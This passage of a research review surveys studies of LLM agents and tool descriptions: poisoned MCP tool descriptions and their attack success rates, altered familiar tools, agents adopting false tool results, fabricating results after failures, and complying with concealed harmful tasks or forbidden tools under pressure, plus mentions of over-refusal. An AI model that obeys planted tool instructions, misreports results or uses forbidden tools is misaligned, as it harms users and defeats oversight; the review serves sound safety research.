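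*When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates for hidden instructions. The researchers ran 32 test cases five times each on eight older models in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an attack can do no real damage, then checked files and logs for traces of the harmful action. The attacks' success rate ranged from 72% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. Every model also completed the user's own request more than 90% of the time, so a user would often have had no reason to suspect anything. In some runs, DeepSeek and Claude models detected afterwards that something had gone wrong and tried to undo it.

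Claude 4 Sonnet appears in both of these benchmarks. Hidden instructions worked on it 67% of the time in one and 90% in the other, so the planted texts and the tasks evidently matter a lot. Liu and colleagues wrote their instructions to look like requirements for using the tool, which may be more persuasive than the unrelated orders in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

Liu and colleagues also compared new tools with familiar ones that an attacker had altered. Attacks through altered tools succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 83% for new tools. The researchers conclude that agents, like people, are less suspicious of what they already know. If so, models would treat unfamiliar technologies with a little more care. But the gap could also come from the wording, because the researchers disguised the harmful instruction as routine maintenance in the altered tools and presented it as a strict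 requirement in the new ones.

### Making a tool look preferable

Attacks on tool choice work at least as reliably. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* found that praise alone strongly shifted the choice between identical tools. *MCPXKIT* (2025) reports success rates above 70% both for descriptions that present a tool as the best option and for descriptions of one tool that change how the agent uses another.

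An attacker gains little from having a tool chosen unless the tool then does something harmful, so Zhang and colleagues combined praise with other attacks. The combinations worked between 30% and 43% of the time on average. With GPT-5, the attack almost never worked when the praised tool returned a fake error message or a message posing as the user, but it worked 86% of the time when the tool simply asked for unnecessary information. GPT-5 evidently often chose the praised tool, so it probably resisted the other attacks because it distrusted what the tool returned.

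Overclaiming can have the same effect without any attacker. A tool described as searching local and cloud files looks more useful than one described as searching only local files, so an agent may choose it and then fail at the task because it can't actually search cloud files. The most common mismatch in Shi and colleagues' data therefore also hurts honest developers, whose accurate descriptions have to compete with exaggerated ones.

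### Eighteen models in twelve frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, ready-made software that passes messages between a model and its tools. A framework could check tool descriptions before the model reads them. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested whether any do. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 configurations (11 frameworks and one direct connection to the model), for a total of 9,720 combinations.

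Each agent had access to a legitimate server with five ordinary tools, a malicious server with poisoned ones, and a folder containing a fake secret. The user's request was harmless. An attack counted as successful if the agent made a tool call that advanced the attack, such as one containing the secret or the attacker's address. It also counted if the server that the researchers used in place of the attacker's received a request. To check this automatic scoring, the researchers reviewed 1,259 transcripts by hand. They also ran the full experiment twice, and 93.5% of the combinations gave the same result both times.

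Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the combinations that produced a usable result. The secret demonstrably reached the researchers' server in only 255 of these 2,113 successes. That number understates the danger, because in another 1,067 cases the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call without forwarding it. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained.

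The table gives the success rate for ten of the 18 models.

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 29.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Zhang and colleagues had concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable, since carrying out an attack takes skill with tools. The results for Anthropic's models contradict this, because the newest and strongest ones resisted best. The results for Mistral's models fit it better, since Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think a company's effort on safety training matters more than a model's size or age. This is plausible, but they did not measure that effort.

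Some of the low rates may overstate how well models resist poisoned tools. These attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 3.6% of the time, while those in Liu and colleagues' benchmark succeeded against it 90% of the time. Shaikh and Montaruli did not test how well each model completed its tasks without poisoned tools, so R1 may have resisted the attacks or may just have used its tools badly in this setup. They also based their scenarios on published techniques that may have been in newer models' training data, so a new kind of attack might work better.

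Recognizing an attack did not always prevent it. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description as its reason.

More importantly for unfamiliar tools, these rates mostly measure whether a model obeys a planted instruction, which it can recognize as something the user never asked for. A false claim about what a tool does gives the model no such clue, so a model that refused every planted instruction would still have no reason to refuse version B of tidewell.

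Success also depended on the type of attack. Attacks through a tool's parameters, the inputs it takes, worked 52% of the time, the highest rate of any type, while instructions in invisible characters failed in all 209 attempts. The high rate for parameter attacks is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results, in which agents readily filled in unnecessary inputs.

### What the frameworks contribute

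Nine of the 12 configurations had nearly the same overall success rate, between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed for reasons that had little to do with deliberate defense. Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6% because it rejects two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios that reused the name of a legitimate tool. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because it rarely completed the outgoing call even when the model generated one. Smolagents had the highest rate, 34.4%, possibly because it presents tools to the model as Python code, a format that safety training may not cover well.

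Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that all the resistance they observed came from the models. That is true of deliberate resistance, but their data also show that the choice of framework can matter for a particular model. Across the nine similar configurations, the rate varied by 36.5 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick and by about 10 for the median model. These differences mostly cancel out in the averages, so a developer who has already chosen a model could benefit from testing it in more than one framework.

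The researchers also read the frameworks' code and found that every one passes descriptions to the model without checking their content. None compares a server's current descriptions with earlier ones, so a user would notice a rug pull only by looking at the descriptions again. The study does not give a separate success rate for rug pulls.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of such problems to four organizations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of MCP's own software wrote that the application running the agent should review tool calls. LangChain's developers replied that their library is supposed to pass on information unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that an attacker must already control a server that the user has chosen to trust. Deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, took a similar position but promised to explain the risk better in its documentation.

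Microsoft's argument is fair for a server that runs on the user's own computer, since its code could often steal files directly. A remote server usually has no such access, but it can use the agent's access by planting an instruction. In the experiment, the only tools that could send the secret to the researchers' server belonged to the legitimate server.

Comparing old and new descriptions would catch an instruction planted in a description after approval, but not a change to the server's code that leaves the description the same. An attacker would need only such a code change to turn version A of tidewell into version B.

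## Whether using a tool exposes a false description

An agent that has accepted a false description can still find the mistake when it uses the tool, by comparing the result with what it expected. It may accept the result and carry on, question it, retry with other inputs, or report a problem to the user. Using the tool corrects the agent's misplaced trust only if the result shows that the description is false and the agent acts on that, and often one of these conditions isn't met.

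### What a result can reveal

Some false descriptions would be obvious at the first call, such as that of Shi and colleagues' weather tool, which actually looks up exchange rates. A call can also reveal that a tool lacks a function it is said to have, but less reliably. The file-search tool discussed earlier, for example, is described as covering cloud files but covers only local ones. An agent that searches for a file it knows is in the cloud will get an empty list and may realize that something is wrong, but one that doesn't know where the file is will probably conclude that it doesn't exist.

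*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a tool call that appears to succeed but returns too little for the task, with no notice of the limitation. For example, a tool might return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent then presents those 1,000 as the full set.

Undeclared side effects usually leave no trace in the result. Tidewell could return "14 files compressed" in both version A and version B and be correct both times. To discover the deletion, the agent would have to look elsewhere, for instance by listing the folder afterwards, and it has little reason to do so if it believes the description. According to *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), common agent designs and benchmarks assume that a tool's response accurately reflects what the tool did.

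### Errors with and without a warning

Agents are much better at noticing a problem when the tool reports one. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, made tools fail on purpose while six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. The failing tools returned either an explicit error or a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60% or a list missing one item. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked normally, so some of the 58.8% probably reflects a general tendency to report problems.

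Three of the six models were reasoning versions of the other three. The reasoning versions noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next step 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. The judge model saw only what an agent wrote after the result, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as missing it.

Partial results seem to be especially misleading. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents confidently stated a result they had never obtained in 6% to 26% of runs with a tool fault. The share rose to as much as 38% when the tool returned partial data, but when the tool refused outright, agents mostly admitted that they had failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) also found that agents were honest about a failure if the tool's response clearly marked it as one. This is a problem for overclaimed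 functions, because a tool that searches only local files is working as programmed and so returns no error.

### Skills that contradict themselves

Researchers can study the effects of wrong instructions more closely in agent skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and other files that an agent loads when a task calls for them. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 575 skills and confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies. About two thirds of the skills had at least one. Some were contradictions between two documents or between a skill and the computer it was meant to run on. In others, the documentation described something that the scripts did not do.

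The researchers then built 49 tasks, each around one real inconsistency. They wrote the requests so that the most direct solution involved the faulty part, and made a minimally repaired copy of each skill. Three models attempted every task three times with the original skill and three times with the repaired one, which gave 441 pairs of runs, and also attempted the tasks without any skill. Fixed programs checked the output, so the scores do not depend on a judge model.

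The agents read the skill in 97.1% of the runs, so almost all of the differences between models arose after the agents had seen the instructions. The last three columns of the table give the average share of checks that the output passed.

| Model | Followed the inconsistency into failure | Recovered | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 27% | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 |
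| Qwen3.6-35B | 24% | 22% | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12% | 56% | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 |

A run counted as failing because the agent followed the inconsistency if the output failed a relevant check with the original skill but passed it with the repaired one. It counted as a recovery if the agent used the faulty part but the output still passed. In most of the remaining runs, the output failed the check with both versions of the skill, or the agent never used the faulty part.

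All three models did much better with a flawed skill than with none, so an agent that discarded a whole skill over one false statement would usually lose more than it gained. The same is probably true of many tool descriptions, although a single false statement about deletion could do more harm than the rest of the description does good.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest without a skill and recovered most often, which suggests that stronger models are better at working around bad instructions. When following an inconsistency made a model fail, all three models lost about the same amount, between 0.35 and 0.39 points. DeepSeek lost less overall because it failed this way less often. Fan and colleagues say it had 4.9 times fewer such failures than Haiku, but their counts (18 and 44) give a ratio of 2.4.

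Stronger models do not always do better, however. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), they deferred more to a tool built on a graph neural network, a type of program that makes predictions about linked items. They did so even when they had better options of their own. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent can open and rewrite a skill's scripts, but cannot easily see why a neural network made a prediction.

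Overclaiming was the largest source of failure in the skills study, accounting for 41 of the 97 runs in which a model followed an inconsistency into failure. By contrast, models recovered in 13 of 18 cases where the documentation and the code directly contradicted each other. Running the code may not reveal that a promised function is missing, because the output can still look normal. For example, one skill's documentation requires sorting the data before drawing a chart, but its example code doesn't sort. The chart still appears, possibly with its parts in a different order, and only someone who checks the order will notice.

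When the agent did recover, it had spent an average of about 12 turns, or 28% of the run, on the wrong path. The failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Fan and colleagues designed the tasks to make the faulty part hard to avoid. They also mostly excluded from their audit cases where the code does something the documentation leaves out, so the results provide little evidence about silent side effects like tidewell's deletion.

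### Wrong results from familiar tools

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' judgment of results more directly, by altering what three familiar tools returned to 14 models. In the first test, the models used web search to answer 418 factual questions, and a program replaced the correct answer in the search results with a wrong one. In the second, the models asked a sub-agent (another model that does part of the work) to summarize documents, and the summaries contained a false main claim, such as that the transformer uses convolution instead of attention. In the third, the models did arithmetic with a code executor, which multiplied or divided the output by a hidden factor of up to two and sometimes reversed its sign.

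The researchers measured the adoption rate, which is the share of cases in which an agent carries the false content into its final answer. A high adoption rate can be reasonable, because agents use tools to find out things they don't know. The researchers also measured the override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models for the plausible alterations just described.

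| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate was also 54% on questions whose answers never change. A model might reasonably believe a search result that contradicts what it knows about current events, because the answer could have changed, but that reason doesn't apply to these questions. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results. However, the program removed the correct answer from every search result, so the models never found a source that contradicted the false answer.

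Four stronger models did somewhat better on a sample of 90 search questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates of 49% to 59% and override rates of 33% to 40%.

As in the earlier experiments with false documents, agents adopted plausible errors more often. They adopted unrelated answers from search results, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, at an average rate of 12.6%, compared with 36.9% for invented names and absurd numbers or dates. They adopted 56% of the executor's wrong numbers when the sign was right, but 15% when it was reversed. Agents evidently compare results with some expectation, though often a rough one.

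The models also adopted false summaries less often when they knew the subject. The adoption rate was 24.0% for well-known papers published before the models' knowledge cutoffs and 55.4% for papers published after them. This fits the earlier finding that models follow false sentences about obscure subjects more often than about famous ones. The override rate for the new papers was 49.4%, but this is hard to interpret because the models could not have read these papers in training and presumably guessed the correct claims from their titles.

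Misleading results can cancel out the benefit of a tool. Yang and colleagues also gave six models problems that required looking up a fact and doing a calculation. The models solved over 98% of them when the tools worked, but only 20% to 26% when both tools returned errors. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents that kept receiving misleading results could do worse than the same agents without any tool feedback. A tool that is wrong every time is evidently much worse than a skill with one false statement.

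### Noticing an error and passing it on

Many of these agents seem to have suspected that something was wrong. Nearly all of the models called the code executor more often when its output was false. Full written reasoning is available for two Qwen models. In the 355 runs where Qwen3-30B-Think adopted a false number from the executor, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 87.9% of the time and the correct number 73.0% of the time, but the model never warned the user. In such runs, the larger Qwen3-235B-Think mentioned a conflict 96.0% of the time and the correct number 64.2% of the time, and it warned the user 6.9% of the time.

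Warnings appeared in only 4.2% of the answers that passed on false content from search or the executor, and in 1.5% when the model Muse Glimmer-30B is excluded. It is less clear how often the other models detected the errors. The GPT and Gemini models show only summaries of their reasoning, and GPT-5.4-mini's summaries mentioned a conflict in just 4.1% of the executor runs. The researchers also counted remarks about rounding or formatting as conflicts, so some of the conflicts counted for the Qwen models may not have involved the false value.

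Yang and colleagues trained probes on the activations of three open models to distinguish correct executor results from false ones, using only cases in which the model had accepted the result. The probes reached an AUC of at least 0.993, where 1 is perfect. The activations therefore clearly reflected the difference, but as with the earlier probes for conflicting passages, the models did not necessarily use this information.

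On average, six models adopted a false number 40.2% of the time when it came from the executor, but only 1.8% when the user stated it and 3.8% when it appeared as background text. Models may trust a computer's arithmetic more than a person's. But the tool version's prompt also told them to use the tool to solve the problem, so some may have passed on its output because that seemed to be the task. With search results and summaries, adoption was about as high when the user supplied the text as when a tool did, and search results misled the models slightly more as background text.

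### Instructions, labels and further training

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompt. The first told the models to compare a result with what they already knew, the second to make one different check if the two conflicted, and the third to tell the user about any conflict. The table gives the average adoption rate for six models and also shows the new papers separately.

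| Added instruction | Search | Sub-agent, all documents | Sub-agent, papers after the cutoff | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 58.2% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 58.3% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 55.4% | 38.6% |

The instruction to compare helped most with search and summaries, but it also made the models less likely to accept correct information. When search results were correct, it lowered their accuracy from 94.2% to 90.9%. The researchers prefer the instruction to verify, which barely affected accuracy when the tools' output was correct.

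For the new papers, however, the instruction to verify had no effect. It applied only when a result conflicted with what the model knew, and the models knew almost nothing about these papers. Repeating a request or a search would not have helped either, because the sub-agent always returned the same summary for a given document and the program inserted the same wrong answer into the search results each time. Verification might work better with an independent source. For an unfamiliar tool, an instruction would have to require a check even when nothing seems wrong.

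The researchers also attached reliability labels to the false search results and told the models to consider them. The label "low" reduced the average adoption rate from 75.4% to 70.3%, while "high" left it at 74.9%. Naming a source had little effect, and the models adopted false results attributed to Reuters (72.2%) about as often as those attributed to X (71.1%). Without the instruction to consider the labels, none of them had a statistically significant effect on average. The models made little use of the labels, though accurate ones are probably still worth having.

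More training did not solve the problem. The best of four methods rewarded three open models for preferring answers that did not adopt false results. It lowered adoption in all three, but by at most 4.7 percentage points. Changing the activations directly worked better for one model, Qwen3-30B. A small change reduced its adoption of false executor results from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with those results from 23% to 29%. After a large change, it solved only 10% of the problems even when the executor was right.

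Some agents may pass on bad results because they treat an answer as required. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents that received a warning about a result still gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time. The rate fell to 18.2% when a short prompt allowed the answer "cannot be determined". This approach requires something else to detect the problem first. When Kraishan only asked two Claude models to check whether each result was what they expected, they detected no more errors than before.

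### From wrong results to wrong descriptions

Yang and colleagues changed what tools returned but not their descriptions, so their rates do not directly measure trust in false descriptions. In one sense, though, the changes made the descriptions false. The code executor's description says that it runs Python code and returns the output, but it returned something else. The agents were in a good position to notice, because they could do most of the arithmetic themselves, but they still passed on about a third of the false results.

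An agent using a new tool has less to check the result against, since much of what it expects comes from the description. If the description and the result contain the same error, they will match. Agents would therefore probably miss many false descriptions of unfamiliar tools, even after using them. The size of the effect is uncertain, because models may trust web search and Python more than a tool they have never seen. The study also can't show whether an agent that catches one bad result stops believing the tool's description.

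Huang (2026), in *SPRING-5*, comes closer by testing faulty descriptions. The benchmark has 20 simulated tools, each with one planted defect in its description, often a missing rule that a competent engineer would not guess. Huang also tested a rule that already existed in another benchmark, which simulates an online shop. There, the description of the order-lookup tool includes a warning that order numbers start with "#". Huang measured the effect of deleting the warning and its example by counting tool calls and adding 25 for every wrong answer. The total rose from the ideal level to 17.4 times that level. Because of the penalty for wrong answers, this measure mostly reflects how often the agent fails.

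Huang tested two versions of GPT-5.6 with the faulty descriptions. The weaker one gave a wrong answer in 1,597 of 2,644 sessions, and 54% of the sessions with wrong answers had no error message, refusal or retry. The stronger one was wrong in 303 of 664 sessions, and half of those errors came without any such sign. Both performed close to ideally with accurate descriptions, so the faulty ones clearly caused the errors. Huang chose the defects partly because they seemed likely to cause silent failures, and most were omissions, so the rates for ordinary false descriptions could differ.

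### Learning from repeated use

An agent might learn over many uses that a tool is unreliable, and models can adjust their trust if they see the results. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios with an imperfect partner. In each scenario, the model made three decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, check the partner's work or do the job itself. The prompt stated the rules and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, while the other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. Many errors came from too much caution. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 paid to test the partner in 29 of 32 scenarios where the test was not worth the price.

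An agent would learn much less from using Tidewell, because it would see only that the compression had worked. In version B, a hundred successful runs could make the tool look more trustworthy even though each run deleted more files.

Even when an agent learns something about a tool, it will start the next conversation with the same description unless someone saves the lesson. Huang tested whether a model could improve faulty descriptions by reading records of earlier sessions. A single rewrite based on all 172 records closed 33% of the gap in cost between the faulty descriptions and ideal performance. A method that rewrote descriptions as sessions came in, using only 24 of the records, closed 13%. The amount of evidence seems to explain most of this difference, because the single rewrite had no clear advantage when it used a similar number of records. A version that was also told which answers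 were wrong, and could revise the descriptions over several rounds, closed 58%. Ordinary records don't show which answers were wrong, and more than half of the wrong answers in them looked like successful uses of the tool.

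## Dangerous tools described as harmless

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but that training helps only if the model can recognize that an action is harmful. Most research on refusal uses requests whose harm is obvious. An agent that runs version B of tidewell destroys records its company had to keep, but treats the task as routine maintenance.

### From description to refusal

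Refusal can be divided into four steps. The model reads what the tool does, infers what effects a call would have, judges whether those effects are harmful, and decides whether to refuse. Networks may not work through these steps in order, but separating them helps to locate failures. If the description is false, the first step goes wrong, and the model can carry out the other three correctly and still take the wrong action. In version B, the model reads that tidewell compresses old log files, infers that the files will take up less space, correctly judges this harmless, and makes the call.

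If the hazard is already known, a model's parametric knowledge can correct the second step of the chain. Suppose a document recommends mixing bleach with an acidic cleaner and calls the mixture safe. A model has almost certainly learned that this releases chlorine gas, so it can infer the real effect despite the description. It may still go along with a well-written text, as in the earlier experiments with false documents.

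When a hazard is new, the description may be a model's only evidence of what the tool does. For example, if the Ostrel kettle's supposed cleaning cycle turned off the protection against boiling dry, the model would have no information that contradicted the manual. Training the model to refuse harmful actions more firmly would not help, because the model would not classify the action as harmful. Such training might also make it refuse more harmless tools.

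### Who is deceived

Sometimes the user knows the truth and hides it from the model. For instance, a user who wants help with fraud may describe it as research. The request may still contain clues, because the user has to ask for the harmful result in some form.

In version B of tidewell, the false description comes from the tool's developer. The user wants the logs compressed, so a model that judged the user's intentions perfectly would still find nothing wrong. Asking the user for confirmation may not help, since the user probably knows no more about tidewell than the model does.

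Agents seem to do badly when the user's instruction is innocent. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested computer-use agents on tasks where harm arises even though the user asked for nothing harmful. For each task, every model that worked without a separate agent framework, except the Claude models, went ahead in at least one of three attempts. This measure makes the problem look worse than a single run would, but these models evidently had no reliable way of stopping.

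A third party can also benefit when its tool resembles an honest one. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026), agents confused one provider's tool with another's most often when the name, description and input schema all matched. A description that is accurate for one tool can therefore be false for another, and an agent could not detect this from the wording alone.

### Weaker refusal around tools

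Models with tools refuse harmful requests less reliably, even when the harm is obvious. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, KU Leuven, 2026) measured this in eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The study used AgentHarm, a public collection of harmful requests with the simulated tools needed to carry them out.

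Each model received the same requests in four settings. In the first, it answered in ordinary conversation without tools. In the second, a system prompt told it that it was an autonomous agent, but it still had no tools. In the third, it could see the tools, including the harmful one, but the prompt told it to answer in prose. In the fourth, the prompt told it to carry out the request with the tools. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

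| Model | Conversation | Agent prompt only | Tools visible | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
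| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower when the model acted through tools than when it answered in conversation. The agent prompt alone had little effect. Between 35% and 88% of the drop appeared once the tools were visible, even though the model was supposed to answer in prose.

Some of the drop may come from how the researchers measured refusal, since they used a judge model for conversations but checked for calls to the harmful function when tools were present. The conversational rates may also reflect a general tendency to over-refuse. In conversation, gpt-oss-20b refused about half of the benchmark's harmless requests, citing harm. Still, these problems could hardly explain all of the fall from 94% to 10%.

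To find where the failure occurs, the researchers subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones in each setting. The difference gives a direction in the network that separates the two kinds of request. The direction found in conversation also separated harmful from harmless requests when the model had tools, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91, so the network still contained information about the harm.

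In conversation, models refused even requests that registered as only slightly harmful, but with tools they mostly complied until the harm signal passed a much higher threshold. The gap was widest for the third of requests with the weakest harm signal, where refusal rates were 43 to 98 points lower with tools. The third step of the chain still largely worked, but the fourth had become more permissive.

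These requests were openly harmful, and the tools were described accurately. The study therefore shows that models refuse less readily when they have tools, but it doesn't show whether a false description would mislead them. The two problems could compound, because a mild description presumably makes the harm less obvious, and a model with tools needs clearer signs of harm than usual before it refuses.

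Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found a similar gap with five other open models and 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They repeated the harmful requests that each model had refused in chat, this time with tools available, and between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call, depending on the model. Command R had the lowest rate, but it rarely called any tool, so its low rate doesn't show good judgment. A system prompt with explicit safety rules helped some models a lot. It lowered Gemma's rate to 3%, from 25% with a neutral prompt, but barely changed Mistral's.

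Gupta and colleagues also examined a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. In four of the five models, the signal along it was weaker when tools were present, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. The weaker signal may be partly a side effect of a very different prompt rather than a sign that the model perceives less harm, since Rodríguez and colleagues found that adding tools shifted activations along their harm direction no more than along random ones. When Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its level in chat, they prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model stopped calling tools at all.

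Commercial models have the same weakness to a smaller degree. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 models harmful questions about images, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in or reading text. The rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools for every model, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For the five commercial models, it rose from 22.1% to 26.3%.

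Failures became more common with each additional tool call, and repeating the user's request just before the final answer reduced them. The content of the tool results was not the main cause, since a fake zoom tool that returned the original image led to about as many failures as a real one. The models apparently lost track of the request as other material accumulated. An agent that reads long tool descriptions might have the same problem, though this experiment didn't vary their length.

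### Users who hide their purpose

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, studied deceitful users directly. Their benchmark, OASIS, has 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones. The harmful tasks have three levels of concealment, from stating the goal openly to hiding a harmful step in a plausible workflow. They also have three levels of complexity, set by the number of tool calls required. The 53 simulated tools are general ones, such as web search, so a model has to judge each call by its purpose.

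At nearly every level of complexity, all eight models refused less often as concealment increased. Complexity had no consistent effect, and some models refused more of the longest tasks. The researchers attribute this to agents failing at the task rather than recognizing the danger.

The table shows five of the models. In the first column, the models chose their own tools, and in the second, the researchers supplied the right tool for each step. The last two columns show the share of refusals that came after the agent had started work and the average share of harmful steps it carried out.

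| Model | Refused, own choice of tools | Refused, tools supplied | Refusals made mid-task | Harmful steps carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 91.5% | 74.8% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74.4% | 93.9% | 2.9% | 24.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.5% | 63.2% | 9.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 78.1% | 4.1% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.2% | 70.1% | 3.9% | 68.9% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the effort of planning distracts models from safety. They may be right, but a model given the tools can also see where the task is heading, which would make the harm easier to infer. Most of these models decided at the start whether to proceed and rarely stopped after that. GPT-5, however, usually began with the harmless steps and refused when it reached a harmful one. This habit could also help with a falsely described tool, but only if a later step reveals the harm. Version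 B of tidewell reports success, so the model would see no sign of harm.

It is less clear that the models were deceived. Ma and colleagues asked them before each harmful task whether it could cause harm, and the models said yes more than 99% of the time, so they may have recognized the harm and gone ahead anyway. But the question itself could prompt suspicion. The researchers also don't report how often the models said yes about harmless tasks, and a model that called every task potentially harmful would score just as well.

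Agents that operate phones show a similar pattern. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), most commercial agents sometimes refused openly malicious tasks, such as threats, but rarely reacted when an ordinary-looking action hid the harmful purpose. Several open agents never refused a task, whether or not its harmful purpose was hidden.

### Which words a model reacts to

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) studied what signs of harm models look for, using seven small open models and a single tool that fetches a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests included the address of a relevant page. The models called the tool for 8% to 90% of these requests, compared with 95% to 100% when the user only wanted a summary of the same page.

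The researchers split 147 of the requests into a topic (such as a controlled substance), an operation (such as explaining how to produce it) and a degree of detail (such as step by step). They then wrote all eight combinations in which each part was either original or neutral. If r is the share of requests for which a model calls the tool, the effect of the operation is

effect = ¼ Σ [r(operation neutral) − r(operation original)]

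where the sum runs over the four combinations of the other two parts. A neutral operation raised the calling rate by 19 points on average, a neutral topic by 8 and the removal of the detail by 7. The effect of the operation varied from −6 to 40 points between models. Three commercial models showed the same order, with effects of 23 to 51 points for the operation.

When the user asked about the same dangerous topic for a protective or educational purpose, six of the seven models called the tool almost every time, so the topic alone did not stop most of them. This is mostly sensible, because a request for a neutral operation is often less harmful. The changes altered what the user was asking for, rather than disguising a harmful request.

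The result is still worrying for falsely described tools. A model learns which operation a new tool performs from the tool's description. If models depend on the operation more than on the topic, a description that misstates the operation takes away the evidence they use most. This is an inference, because Nawal and colleagues varied the requests in this test, not the tool descriptions.

Another test added text discouraging unsafe calls to the tool description, a safety warning to the system prompt, or both. Across these defenses, harmful calls fell by an average of 14 points in six models, but with both in place the models still called the tool for 6% to 72% of the harmful requests. In 33.6% of the harmful calls, the model refused in words but called the tool in the same turn.

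### Changing only a tool's name

A more direct test keeps a tool's harmful effect the same and changes only how the prompt presents it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) did this by changing the tools' names. It gave 12 models simulated tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the copying of AI systems. Each task offered a safe tool and a forbidden one, both suited to the job, but the safe one always returned an error. Messages then put the model under growing pressure to finish, for instance by citing a deadline.

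The forbidden tool had either an alarming name or an innocuous one, while its description, function and explicit warning about consequences stayed the same. On average, models used the tool in 46.9% of tasks when the name was alarming and 64.2% when it was innocuous. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 15.8% to 59.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 12.2% to 47.1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate barely changed, but it was already 78% with the alarming name.

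The warning was still in the prompt, and when Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the tool, they answered "no" in more than 99% of cases. A harmless-looking name could therefore affect the models' choice without deceiving them, seemingly because it no longer reminded them of the danger when they were choosing.

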